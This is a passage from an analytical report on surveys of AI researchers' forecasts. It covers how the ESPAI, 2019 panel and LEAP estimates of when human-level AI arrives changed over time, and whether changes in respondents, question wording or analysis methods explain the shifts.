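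Neither the HLMI date nor the median chance of an extremely bad outcome changed much between 2016 and 2022, so they don't explain the earlier rise in support for safety research. Respondents did become less confident of an extremely good outcome, which could make research on reducing risks seem more worthwhile. They may also have been thinking of harms far short of extinction. When AI Impacts asked about eleven such scenarios in 2023, 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening economic inequality. AI Impacts had not asked those questions before, so the answers don't show whether such concerns had grown since 2016.

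## What the same people said when asked twice

Unlike the ESPAI waves, a panel survey can show whether individuals changed their minds, because the same people answer the same questions again.

A panel also needs fewer people to detect a change of a given size. Suppose that answers have a standard deviation of σ and that *n* people answer each time. If the two groups are separate samples, the variance of the difference between their averages is 2σ²/*n*. If the same people answer both times, and the correlation between their first and second answers is *r*, the variance is

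2σ²(1 − *r*)/*n*,

because subtracting one answer from the other removes each person's lasting optimism or pessimism. With a correlation of 0.8, a panel of 49 people is as precise as two separate samples of 245. With a correlation of 0.5, it is only as precise as two samples of 98.

Panels have their own problems. Many people don't reply the second time, which shrinks the group and may leave it with a different mix of opinions. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which would hide a real change in their views. Taking part may also affect what people think, since someone who forecasts AI progress every month probably follows AI news more closely than a colleague who doesn't.

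### The researchers who answered in 2016 and 2019

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. Eighty-four (24%) replied, and the team could match 49 of them to usable HLMI forecasts from both years. These people saw the original 2016 definition of HLMI, while the new 2019 sample saw the looser one. They got the same framing as in 2016, with fixed probabilities for 27 and fixed years for 22. More than three years had passed, so few are likely to have remembered their numbers.

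The table shows the years when the aggregate forecasts reach each probability. It uses the 2019 averaging method throughout, so the 50% year for all 2016 respondents is 2058 instead of the published 2061.

| Chance of HLMI | All 2016 respondents | Recontacted group, in 2016 | Same group, in 2019 | New sample, in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2037 | 2042 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2058 | 2062 | 2076 | 2060 |
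| 90% | 2106 | 2105 | 2134 | 2107 |

In 2016, the recontacted group's aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2062. In 2019, that date was 2076, and the chance of HLMI by 2050 had fallen from 31% to 18%. The passing of time without HLMI explains almost none of the change, because the group's 2016 forecast had put less than 1% on HLMI arriving by 2025.

The new sample's date of 2060 was almost the same as the date for all 2016 respondents, so comparing the two separate samples suggests that opinion was stable, even though the panel seems to have become more doubtful. The panel's shift could be due to chance. To test this, Zhang and colleagues measured the area between the panel's 2016 and 2019 curves and the largest vertical gap between them, which was 19 percentage points around 2075. They then repeatedly shuffled the year labels on the answers and measured both again. The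 shuffled area was at least as large as the real one in 10% of cases, and the shuffled gap was at least as large in 11%, so neither result was significant at the 5% level.

A panel of 49 people is weak evidence of stability. The shift was about as large as the thirteen-year drop between the 2022 and 2023 waves, but the panel was too small to distinguish it from noise.

The two halves of the panel also changed differently. In the fixed-years half, the average probability of HLMI within 20 years fell from 21% to 11%, and within 40 years from 42% to 25%. If views had not changed, both averages should have risen slightly, because the deadlines were three years later. A test of paired answers gave a p-value of 0.03 for this half. In the fixed-probabilities half, the median wait for a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40, which puts the date about four years earlier. The p-value for that half was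 0.86. If researchers in general had become more doubtful, both halves should have shown it. Doubling the smaller p-value, a standard correction for running two tests, raises it to just above 0.05.

### Who came back

Only 14% of the 2016 respondents who replied again in 2019 had undergraduate degrees from Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply, a gap of about three standard errors. In both surveys, researchers with Asian degrees forecast earlier dates than those with North American degrees, so the panel lost a disproportionate number of people who forecast early dates. This may be why the 2016 forecast of those who replied again was four years later than that of the whole 2016 sample.

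Dropout of this kind alone cannot explain the move to 2076, because the same 49 people gave both sets of answers. It could still skew the result if the people who left would have revised their forecasts differently. For example, someone with a short timeline in 2016 might have shortened it further by 2019, and the panel data would not include that change.

On other measures the two groups looked much alike. Those who replied had an average of 2,687 citations in 2016, compared with 2,729 for the rest, and had started their PhDs about a year earlier. When Zhang and colleagues put all the traits they had into one regression, no trait was significantly related to replying, not even an Asian degree. They had no data on how interested each person was in questions about the future of AI, which probably matters most.

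Sixty-eight people in the panel answered the question about HLMI's long-run effect on humanity in both years. Their average score was 0.48 in 2016 and 0.47 in 2019, while the average across everyone surveyed rose slightly. Since the panel didn't become more optimistic, that rise may have come from the new respondents, if it was more than chance.

### The panel's milestone forecasts

Forty-one of the recontacted researchers also gave new forecasts for the milestones they had seen in 2016. Between one and ten people forecast each of the 18 milestones. The year by which a milestone was given a 50% chance of being reached moved later for ten milestones and earlier for eight, whereas in the new sample it moved earlier for 13.

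With groups this small, the aggregate dates depend on one or two people. In 2016, one researcher gave AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition within 200 years. In 2019, the same person said 5 years. The only panelist who forecast when AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller went from 50 years to 70, while the new sample's date for that milestone moved almost 25 years earlier. Five people forecast when AI would be able to work out the equations governing a virtual world, and their combined date moved 12 years earlier with the 2019 averaging method but 22 years later with the 2016 one.

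The questions may not have been the same either. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), a member of the 2019 team wrote that the recontacted people got exactly the questions they had answered in 2016, for both HLMI and the milestones. The team's paper matches this for HLMI but describes changes to the milestone questions. They now asked when someone would achieve the milestones and make this public, instead of when AI could "feasibly" reach them, and used horizons of 1, 5 and 10 years instead of 10, 20 and 50.

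The new wording should produce later dates, since a lab may not bother to do something it could. Across all the milestones, the 2016 and 2019 forecasts did not differ significantly (p = 0.68). In the fixed-probabilities half, the forecast waits were longer in 2019 (p = 0.04), but the wording alone might explain that. That half's HLMI forecasts had not moved later, so there is no consistent sign of growing pessimism in the panel.

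### No known panel covers the arrival of ChatGPT

AI Impacts set up a larger panel in 2022. It contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and asked them the same questions as before, rather than a new random selection of questions. Up to 876 people were eligible, so a 24% reply rate would have produced about 210 pairs of answers. AI Impacts does not seem to have published the results. The answers would in any case predate the release of ChatGPT, the main event of the period.

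No known dataset links the same conference authors' answers from before and after ChatGPT's release. Some people probably answered both the 2022 and 2023 waves, since researchers often publish at the same conferences year after year. If the survey team can link their answers, it could show directly how much of the thirteen-year drop came from people changing their minds.

### LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. It surveys the same people every month and plans to continue through 2028. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says this design could separate real changes in belief from noise and identify which experts revise their forecasts most appropriately.

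*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three waves. The institute recruited 339 experts, choosing prominent people policymakers would be likely to consult. They include 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Only some would qualify for ESPAI, which invites anyone who has published at certain conferences. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their forecasts in writing.

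LEAP also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. Most of the superforecasters ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The others earned the title through their record on a public forecasting site.

In the first wave, panelists forecast how much AI will have affected society by 2040, using the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 one of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 one of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans. Panelists gave each level a probability, with the total adding up to 100%. A person's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by these probabilities.

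The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question between April 20 and May 11, 2026, about nine months after the first answers. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average expected level for each group.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

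The figures for experts and superforecasters come from the same 264 people, who completed both waves. That is about two-thirds of the original 399, a much higher rate than the 49 out of 352 in the 2019 study. The institute gives no matching count for the public, so it is less clear that the public's two averages come from the same people.

The typical forecast moved from level 7, the technology of the decade, towards level 8, the technology of the century. Among the experts who answered twice, the share who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from level 7, at 38%, to level 8, at 43%. Experts as a group still gave a modest average probability to level 9 or above, 32% in summer 2025 and 35% in spring 2026.

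Individual answers changed more than the averages did. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% moved up by more than one and 11% moved down by more than one. Surveying different people each time would have shown only the small net rise, not the changes in both directions. Some of that movement is probably noise, since people rarely divide 100% among ten levels the same way twice.

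The net rise is still larger than chance would easily produce. The institute reports no significance test, but if a quarter of people moved by more than one level and the changes were roughly normal, their standard deviation was about 0.9 levels. The panel started with only 60 superforecasters, so at least 200 or so of the 264 people must have been experts. The standard error of the experts' average change is then about 0.06, roughly a third of their 0.20 shift.

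This is the clearest evidence so far that individuals have changed their minds about AI, although the change was small and came in answers to a question that ESPAI doesn't ask. LEAP began two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, so it cannot show what happened between 2022 and 2023.

### The dispute over what panelists were predicting

In November 2025, soon after the first LEAP results came out, readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to how the institute had reported one of them. The question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and panelists predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. Murphy and colleagues instead reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that it would match the slow one.

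Yarrow Bouchard, a forum user, noticed the discrepancy. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through why it matters. Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert also expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it isn't. The expected share is then

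0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%,

well above the expert's own 23%. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. A rule that penalizes squared errors, which LEAP uses, rewards the expected share of 36%. A rule that penalizes absolute errors rewards the median outcome, which is 20%.

Opposite beliefs can also lead to the same answer. One panelist might predict that half the panel will choose "rapid" because they think rapid progress is as likely as not, and another because they think the panel will choose at random whatever happens.

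The institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say that the state of AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. It defended the question, saying that researchers can score a prediction about the panel's answers in 2030 even if people still disagree then about how fast progress has been. Ezra Karger, a co-author, added that none of the report's five main findings depended on this result, and titotal agreed that the error did not invalidate the rest.

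The correction fixed the description but not the answers people had already given. The question ran to three and a half pages, most of it describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. Some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress and others gave the expected vote, and nobody can now tell which answers are which. A confusing question matters less for measuring change, as long as people misread it the same way both times.

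### When LEAP panelists expect AGI

In the spring 2026 wave, the institute asked a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that also depended on the panel's future opinion, but this time it asked for a probability. Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they would expect this to happen, if it does.

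The question counts a commercially available system as AGI if it meets two criteria:

- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that this happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, with a median date of 2047.

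These dates are earlier than an unconditional forecast would be, because they leave out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. Someone who gave exactly the median expert's answers would put the overall chance at 40% by 2050 (half of 80%) and at 50% by about 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%.

ESPAI's 50% year for HLMI in 2023 was 2047, earlier than LEAP's dates for AGI, even though HLMI is in most respects harder to achieve because it includes physical work and the machines must be cheaper than people. LEAP's later dates don't necessarily mean that its experts are more skeptical than conference authors, because the LEAP question resolves only after a majority of panelists recognizes AGI, which could take years after such a system exists.

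## Whether a different mix of respondents explains the change

No known study surveyed the same researchers before and after the release of ChatGPT, so the case that researchers changed their minds between 2022 and 2023 depends on whether the two survey waves reached similar people. The survey team changed several things between the waves.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Venues | NeurIPS and ICML | The same two plus ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR |
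| Authors invited | A random half | Everyone with a findable address |
| Payment | None mentioned | $50 |
| Time to reply | About seven weeks | Nine days for most people |
| Earlier results linked in the invitation | 2016 survey | 2016 and 2022 surveys |
| Respondents who finished | 536 (73%) | 2,650 (95%) |

Inviting only half of the authors in 2022 should not matter, because the team picked them at random. A random half has the same expected mix of opinions as the whole, and the smaller sample only adds noise, which Yuen's test accounts for. The other changes could have altered the mix.

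### Venues, payment and unfinished surveys

Grace and colleagues checked the effect of the new venues by splitting the 2023 answers. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 1,895 (58%) had published at NeurIPS or ICML and 1,375 had published only at the four added venues. Between the groups they compared, the 50% year differed by 0.25 years for HLMI and 6.3 years for FAOL. Only two other forecasts differed by more than 0.6 years: beating professional testers at all Atari games (4.5 years) and telephone banking (1.3 years). Grace and colleagues do not give the direction of these differences, and they describe the comparison both as old venues against new ones and as old venues against the full sample. On either reading, adding the venues moved the HLMI date by at most a quarter of a year, compared with a total drop of 13 years, and the FAOL date by at most about six years, compared with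 a total drop of 48.

The effect of payment is harder to judge. AI Impacts' account of its 2022 methods does not mention payment, and the 2023 pilot compared a $50 payment with none, which suggests that payment was not already routine. Offering $50 for a survey that takes a median of 16 minutes should attract people with no special interest in the future of AI. People who had thought little about the subject gave lower probabilities on the extinction questions, so payment may have contributed to the fall in the mean chance of an extremely bad outcome, from 14% to 9%. Its effect on the HLMI date is unclear. The team assigned people to the two pilot groups at random, so comparing the groups could test the effect directly, but each had only 1,003 people. At a 15% response rate, that is about 90 HLMI forecasts per group, too few to detect a difference of several years.

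The response rate fell from 17% to 15% despite the payment. The shorter deadline may have caused some of the drop, and larger mailings tend to get lower response rates. The two rates may not be strictly comparable, because the 2023 figure excludes 1,607 addresses that bounced. Including them would lower it to 14%.

The difference in completion rates can't explain much of the change in the HLMI date. The team asks each respondent about either HLMI or FAOL. In 2022, 461 people gave a usable answer about HLMI and 202 about FAOL, together 90% of the 738 respondents. Only 75 respondents gave no usable answer to either, so at least 127 of the 202 people who left the survey early had already given their dates. In 2023, 1,714 people gave a usable answer about HLMI and 774 about FAOL, also 90% of respondents. Dropout may still have distorted the 2022 answers to later questions, such as those on risk.

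### Recognizing the survey

Many people invited in October 2023 could already have heard of the survey, because the *New York Times*, the *Economist* and others had cited the 2022 results, mostly in articles about AI risk. The invitation also linked to AI Impacts' page on those results, whose summary begins with a 50% chance of HLMI by 2059, followed by a median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Anyone who anchored on the 2059 date would have forecast HLMI later than they otherwise would have, so the link is more likely to have shrunk the drop than caused it.

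Recognizing the survey or its organizers could also have affected who replied. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace says she sent the 2022 invitations under different logos and affiliations, including the University of Oxford, AI Impacts, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit known for its warnings about AI) and none. All the logos got response rates of 8% to 9% before reminders, and the differences between affiliations looked like noise. She adds that this was not a careful experiment, because she was varying other parts of the invitation at the same time. The comparison also took place before the survey became well known.

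Some people decline to respond because of their views. Two of the twelve who explained their refusal in 2024 said they declined partly because they expected such research to lead to advocacy for slowing AI progress and to attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems, which they wanted to prevent. A tiny informal poll suggested that such motives might account for 10% of non-respondents, though Grace thinks that unlikely.

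### Comparing people who answered with people who did not

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents by gender, region, citations, the year they started a PhD, and whether they worked in industry or academia. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

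Most of these traits had no significant relationship with respondents' forecasts. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about one in ten of each group. But people who had studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner. Since people in Asia were less likely to respond, a representative survey would probably have produced a somewhat earlier date than 2047.

This comparison covers only the 2023 respondents. If people in industry were equally reluctant to answer in both waves, their absence would distort both forecasts in the same way and explain little of the change between them. It could move the forecast date only if who was reluctant had changed, and nobody has published a similar comparison for 2022. When a forum reader asked about self-selection in the 2022 survey, Stein-Perlman, one of its organizers, replied that he didn't think the team had data on it and couldn't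 think of a good way to measure it.

Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These shares limit how much enthusiasts could have moved the result. The aggregate chance of HLMI by 2047 rose from around 35% in the 2022 survey to 50% in the 2023 survey. Suppose that no enthusiasts had answered in 2022, and that the 7.6% who answered in 2023 were all certain of HLMI by 2047. The average would then have risen to 0.076 + 0.924 × 35% ≈ 40%, a third of the way to 50%. The real effect was surely smaller, because not all enthusiasts would have been certain and some must have answered in 2022.

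### How much could region explain?

Of the traits the team measured, the region where respondents took their undergraduate degree made the largest difference. In 2023, those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents did. Even if none of the 2022 respondents and all of the 2023 respondents had studied in Asia, the forecast date would have moved by 11 years, less than the 13 years it actually moved.

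The actual limit is much lower. Among the 1,609 people in the regional breakdown of the 2023 HLMI forecasts, 624 (39%) had studied in Asia. If nobody in the 2022 sample had, the change in mix would have moved the date by about 39% of 11 years, or a little over four years. This is approximate because the aggregate averages probabilities rather than dates. It would still leave a drop of almost nine years.

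The calculation assumes that the regional gap was also 11 years in 2022, but it may have been wider. In the 2016 wave, the time to HLMI was 30 years for respondents from Asia and 74 for those from North America. About a quarter of the 2016 respondents had Asian degrees. If that share was still 25% in 2022 and rose to 39% in 2023, the change would move the date by about a year and a half with the 2023 gap, and by about six years with the 2016 gap. Six years is probably too high, because North Americans gave particularly late dates in 2016 and the whole rise would have had to happen within a single year.

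A change in the number of respondents from each region can move the overall average, but it can't narrow the gap between the regional averages. Because that gap narrowed, the forecasts within at least one region must have changed, although different people may have given them.

### Differences that nobody measured

The team could look up or ask about region, venue and seniority, but researchers' views about AI may also have affected who responded. Two researchers with the same degree, employer and citation count can differ by half a century on when they expect HLMI, and the one who expects it sooner may have been more eager to answer in October 2023, after a year of headlines about AI. Or a skeptic tired of the publicity might have welcomed the chance to object. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so people didn't learn from it that the survey asked about risk, but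 they could still have decided whether to respond based on their views about AI progress.

A simple model shows how strong this effect would have to be. Suppose that the field contains early forecasters, who on average give a 70% chance of HLMI by 2047, and late forecasters, who give 20%. The 2022 average of 35% then requires 30% of respondents to be early forecasters, and the 2023 average of 50% requires 60%. If the field itself did not change, the odds that a respondent was an early forecaster must have risen from 0.3/0.7 to 0.6/0.4:

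(0.6/0.4) ÷ (0.3/0.7) = 3.5.

To explain the whole increase, early forecasters' likelihood of answering, relative to late forecasters', would have to be 3.5 times what it was in 2022. The largest imbalance that Grace and colleagues found, for people in industry, was a factor of about 1.6, and that was a difference between groups in one year rather than a change between years. If early forecasters' relative likelihood of answering had only doubled, the average would have risen to about 43%, which is roughly half of the increase.

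The result depends on how divided the field is. If every researcher were certain either that HLMI would arrive by 2047 or that it would not, a factor of 1.9 would be enough to explain the whole rise. Few people are that certain, so self-selection is unlikely to account for all of the drop, but it could account for a noticeable part, and no published check rules that out.

### Turnover in the field

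Each wave surveys people who published in roughly the previous year, so the average view can change as people enter and leave the field, even if nobody changes their mind.

AI research has grown quickly enough for changes in the mix of respondents to matter. The number of authors at NeurIPS and ICML grew about fivefold between the 2015 and 2021 meetings, or about 30% a year. At that rate, at least 23% of one year's authors had not been authors the year before. Some are experienced researchers who had published elsewhere or skipped a year, but many are probably students.

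Suppose a quarter of the 2023 respondents were newcomers and the rest still gave HLMI a 35% chance by 2047. The newcomers would have had to give it 95% on average to raise the overall average to 50%. Almost none of them could have entered the field because of ChatGPT, since the 2023 survey sampled people who had published papers in 2022, and almost all of those papers were finished before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November.

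Newcomers with such extreme views would stand out when the 2023 respondents are split by experience. Grace and colleagues divided them into quartiles by time in the field and found no significant difference in their HLMI forecasts. They found none between quartiles by citation count either. The groups were small, with 36 to 65 people in each experience quartile, presumably because the team had looked up these details for only 369 respondents. A rough calculation shows what such a check could miss. Probabilities lie between 0% and 100%, so their standard deviation is at most 50 percentage points. For a quartile of 52 people compared with the other 156, the standard error of the difference is then at most

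50 × √(1/52 + 1/156) ≈ 8 points,

so a gap of more than about 16 points would probably have been significant. If newcomers gave HLMI a chance 16 points higher than the others did, they would have raised the overall average by only four points. The other three-quarters of respondents would then have averaged 46% in 2023, 11 points above the 2022 average.

In 2023, researchers who had been in the field for several years gave clearly earlier forecasts than the whole field had given in 2022. This is fairly good evidence that turnover did not cause most of the drop. The remaining alternative is that the experienced researchers who answered were not typical of experienced researchers as a whole.

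Turnover could have mattered far more between 2016 and 2022, when at least four-fifths of the people on the author list were new to it. The share of respondents who wanted more safety research rose from 49% to 68% over those years. If the researchers who stayed on the list had not changed their minds, 73% support among the newcomers would have been enough to produce that rise. The unchanged HLMI date is also ambiguous, because newcomers with earlier forecasts could have offset growing doubt among those who stayed. The 2019 results fit that pattern, since the recontacted researchers gave a later date and the new sample's date did not change, but the recontacted group was too small to establish it.

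More experienced researchers were somewhat less worried about risk. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 54% of those who had been in their field for five years or more, 51% after ten years and 48% after twenty. The share varied less with citations, at 59% for people with over 1,000 and 56% for people with over 10,000. If newcomers are more worried, the field's rapid growth should raise the risk estimates, so it cannot explain why the mean fell in 2023, though it may have contributed to the loss of optimism before 2022.

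### How the public data could settle the question

AI Impacts has published anonymized answers from both waves, so anyone could recalculate the 2023 forecast as if its respondents had the same mix as those in 2022. The first step is to keep only the 2023 respondents who published at NeurIPS or ICML. The next is to sort people in both waves into groups by undergraduate region, time in the field, type of employer and how much they had thought about HLMI. Each 2023 respondent in group *g* then gets the weight

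*w* = (share of group *g* in 2022) / (share of group *g* in 2023),

and the aggregate forecast becomes the weighted average of everyone's fitted curves. If Asia-educated people made up 25% of the 2022 respondents and 39% of those in 2023, for instance, each of them would get a weight of 0.64 and everyone else a weight of 1.23.

No one appears to have published this reweighting, though most of the necessary code exists. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) fits a curve to each response and then combines the curves, and the weights would be applied in the second step. If the reweighted 50% year stayed near 2047, the measured differences between the samples could not have caused the drop. If it moved most of the way back to 2060, those differences would explain most of the drop.

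This calculation would be harder with the 2022 data, because more than a quarter of respondents never reached the background questions at the end of the survey. As a result, many people who forecast a date have no recorded region. An analyst could run the calculation twice, assuming first that all of these people had studied in Asia and then that none had, to see how much the missing answers matter.

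Reweighting cannot correct for differences that the questionnaire did not measure, such as how eager each person was to talk about AI. If the data files record when each person replied, an analyst could compare people who answered the first invitation with those who answered only after several reminders, since late repliers are often the closest stand-in for people who never reply. If early and late repliers gave similar dates in both waves, a year of headlines would be much less likely to have changed who chose to answer.

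## Whether wording or analysis explains the change

Even if the same researchers had answered in 2022 and 2023, the forecast date could have moved because of how AI Impacts worded the questions or calculated a date from the answers. Both can have large effects. In 2023, two ways of asking about HLMI gave dates 17 years apart, more than the 13-year drop since 2022.

### Two ways to ask for a date

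The survey team tests the effect of wording by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question, so a large difference in answers between versions must come from the wording.

In 2023, 875 people gave dates for given probabilities of HLMI (the fixed-probabilities framing), and their aggregate forecast reached a 50% chance after 17 years. Another 837 people gave probabilities for given years (the fixed-years framing), and their aggregate forecast reached 50% after 34 years.

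The fitted curves did not create this gap, because it also appears in the answers people typed in, which Adamczewski tabulated. For HLMI, the median answer in the fixed-probabilities group was a 50% chance in 20 years, while the median answers in the fixed-years group were a 30% chance within 20 years and 50% within 40. The gap was wider for FAOL, where the median fixed-probabilities answer was 70 years for a 50% chance and the median fixed-years answer was only a 10% chance within 50 years.

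The effect was about as strong in 2019 as in 2023. Zhang and colleagues ran a regression on the logarithm of the wait for a 50% chance and got a coefficient of −0.57 for the fixed-probabilities framing. They describe the wait as 57% shorter, but a coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic scale makes it e^(−0.57) ≈ 57% as long as the fixed-years wait, or 43% shorter. In 2023 it was 50% as long. Given the margin of error in 2019 (roughly 39% to 83%), the two ratios are consistent with an unchanging effect.

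### Tasks or occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is larger. The 2023 respondents put FAOL about 70 years after HLMI, even though a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job too. Each person saw only one of the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the answers.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap, but they point out that the questions differ in more than the words "tasks" and "occupations". Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question also comes after questions about single occupations, including one that each respondent expects to be among the last automated. In 2023, respondents most often named computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). Someone who has just pictured a job like their own as especially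 hard to automate may well give a late date for all jobs. AI Impacts has not tested these differences separately, so it is unclear which matters most.

The 2023 questionnaire also allowed a third, indirect estimate. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. The team assumed that progress would continue at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years to human-level performance, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. This is weak support for the earlier date, since an area such as speech recognition could reach human level long before machines can do everything.

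### When a wording effect cancels out

A wording effect can make a date unreliable without making the change between two surveys unreliable. Suppose that the average researcher really expects to wait *m* years, and that the wording adds *b* years to every answer. The change between the waves is then

(*m*₂₀₂₃ + *b*) − (*m*₂₀₂₂ + *b*) = *m*₂₀₂₃ − *m*₂₀₂₂,

so the wording effect cancels. If the wording instead multiplies every wait by *c*, the change in years is *c* times too large, but the percentage change is still correct:

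(*c* × *m*₂₀₂₃) / (*c* × *m*₂₀₂₂) = *m*₂₀₂₃ / *m*₂₀₂₂.

The waits for HLMI and FAOL fit the second pattern between 2022 and 2023.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a 50% chance of HLMI | 45 years | 38 years | 24 years |
| Wait for a 50% chance of FAOL | 122 years | 142 years | 93 years |
| Difference | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |
| Ratio | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

Between 2022 and 2023, the difference between the expected waits for HLMI and FAOL shrank by 35 years, while their ratio hardly changed. The answers to both questions therefore support the conclusion that researchers cut the wait by more than a third. The number of years cut depends on the wording, 13 for HLMI and 48 for FAOL, so neither figure is the "true" size of the shift.

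The ratio rose from 2.7 to 3.7 between 2016 and 2022. Either the wording effect grew or the 2016 FAOL figure, which is based on only 97 answers, was off by chance. Whether opinion seems to have changed over that period depends on which question is used.

A constant framing effect also fails to cancel out between surveys if the share of respondents given each framing changes. If the share given the fixed-probabilities framing had been ten percentage points lower in 2022 than in 2023, that alone would have lowered the forecast by roughly two years. But AI Impacts split respondents evenly in both waves, so a ten-point gap is unlikely.

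Nearby questions can also affect answers, as the FAOL block suggests, and AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the questionnaire in 2023. No published experiment shows what effect this had. People may also read the same words differently after a year of using chatbots. Some respondents may have thought of a factory robot when they read "unaided machines" in 2022 and of ChatGPT in 2023. Such a change in how they understood the question is hard to separate from a change in what they believed about AI.

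### Wording in the questions about risk and safety

In 2023, the survey team gave half of the respondents a version of the safety-research question that included an example about bias in AI models. The example could have raised support for safety research among people who care more about fairness than about long-term risk.

The extra example made no detectable difference (p = 0.56). The two groups differed by 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.11 from 1,329 answers, so the example could have moved the average answer by at most about 0.14. The average answer rose by about 0.4 standard deviations between 2016 and 2022, roughly three times that limit. The example also did not exist during that period, so it could not have caused the rise.

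Estimates of extinction risk may be much more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways. The answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, a little less than the gap between 1 in 20 and 1 in 20 million. People gave far lower estimates when the question included the odds of other unlikely events as examples.

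A similar effect could inflate AI researchers' median of 5%, although their quantitative training may protect them somewhat. The people who had thought most about the subject gave higher numbers, when they should have given lower ones if unfamiliarity with small probabilities were inflating the estimates. The long-run question had the same format in 2022 and 2023, so a steady tendency to overestimate cannot explain why its mean answer fell from 14% to 9%.

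### The looser definition in 2019

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked the new respondents a different question. They lowered the bar to just over 90% of economically relevant tasks and dropped the requirement that machines be cheaper. They took the list of tasks from O*NET, a database of what each occupation involves. They also compared machines with how workers performed in 2019, while the original question compares machines with "human workers" in general.

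These differences should all make the target easier and the date earlier. Two others may have made the date later or had no effect. The new question did not tell people to assume that science would continue undisrupted, and its longest fixed horizon was 50 years instead of 40.

The new sample's 50% date was 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 answers under the same method of calculation. The forecasts did not differ significantly in either of two statistical tests (p = 0.60 and p = 0.65). Zhang and colleagues read this as stability. But if researchers gave about the same date for an easier target, they may have become more doubtful, and the looser definition may have hidden the change. Or they may pay little attention to the details of a definition and just forecast "human-level AI", in which case opinion was stable.

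The recontacted researchers, who saw the original definition, gave 2076. The 16-year gap between them and the new sample may not be due to the definition alone, because the two groups were not random halves of one sample and the recontacted group had already given a somewhat later date than its peers in 2016. Showing the original definition to a random half of the new sample would have isolated the definition's effect. Without that comparison, the 2019 date is poor evidence about how opinion moved between 2016 and 2022.

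### Answers of "never"

In 2023, the team replaced "never" with 100 million years, a far larger number than it used in 2022. This change can only make the 2023 forecast later, so it cannot have caused a drop.

It also affected very few people. In Adamczewski's tabulation, the average wait for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, although the median was 50. Each answer of 100 million years among 875 people raises the average by about 114,000 years, so roughly four people must have said "never". The average for a 50% chance was only 1,310 years, so nobody said "never" to that question. Four people among 1,714 can lower the aggregate curve by at most a quarter of a percentage point, which moves the 50% date by a few months at most.

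### Curves and averages

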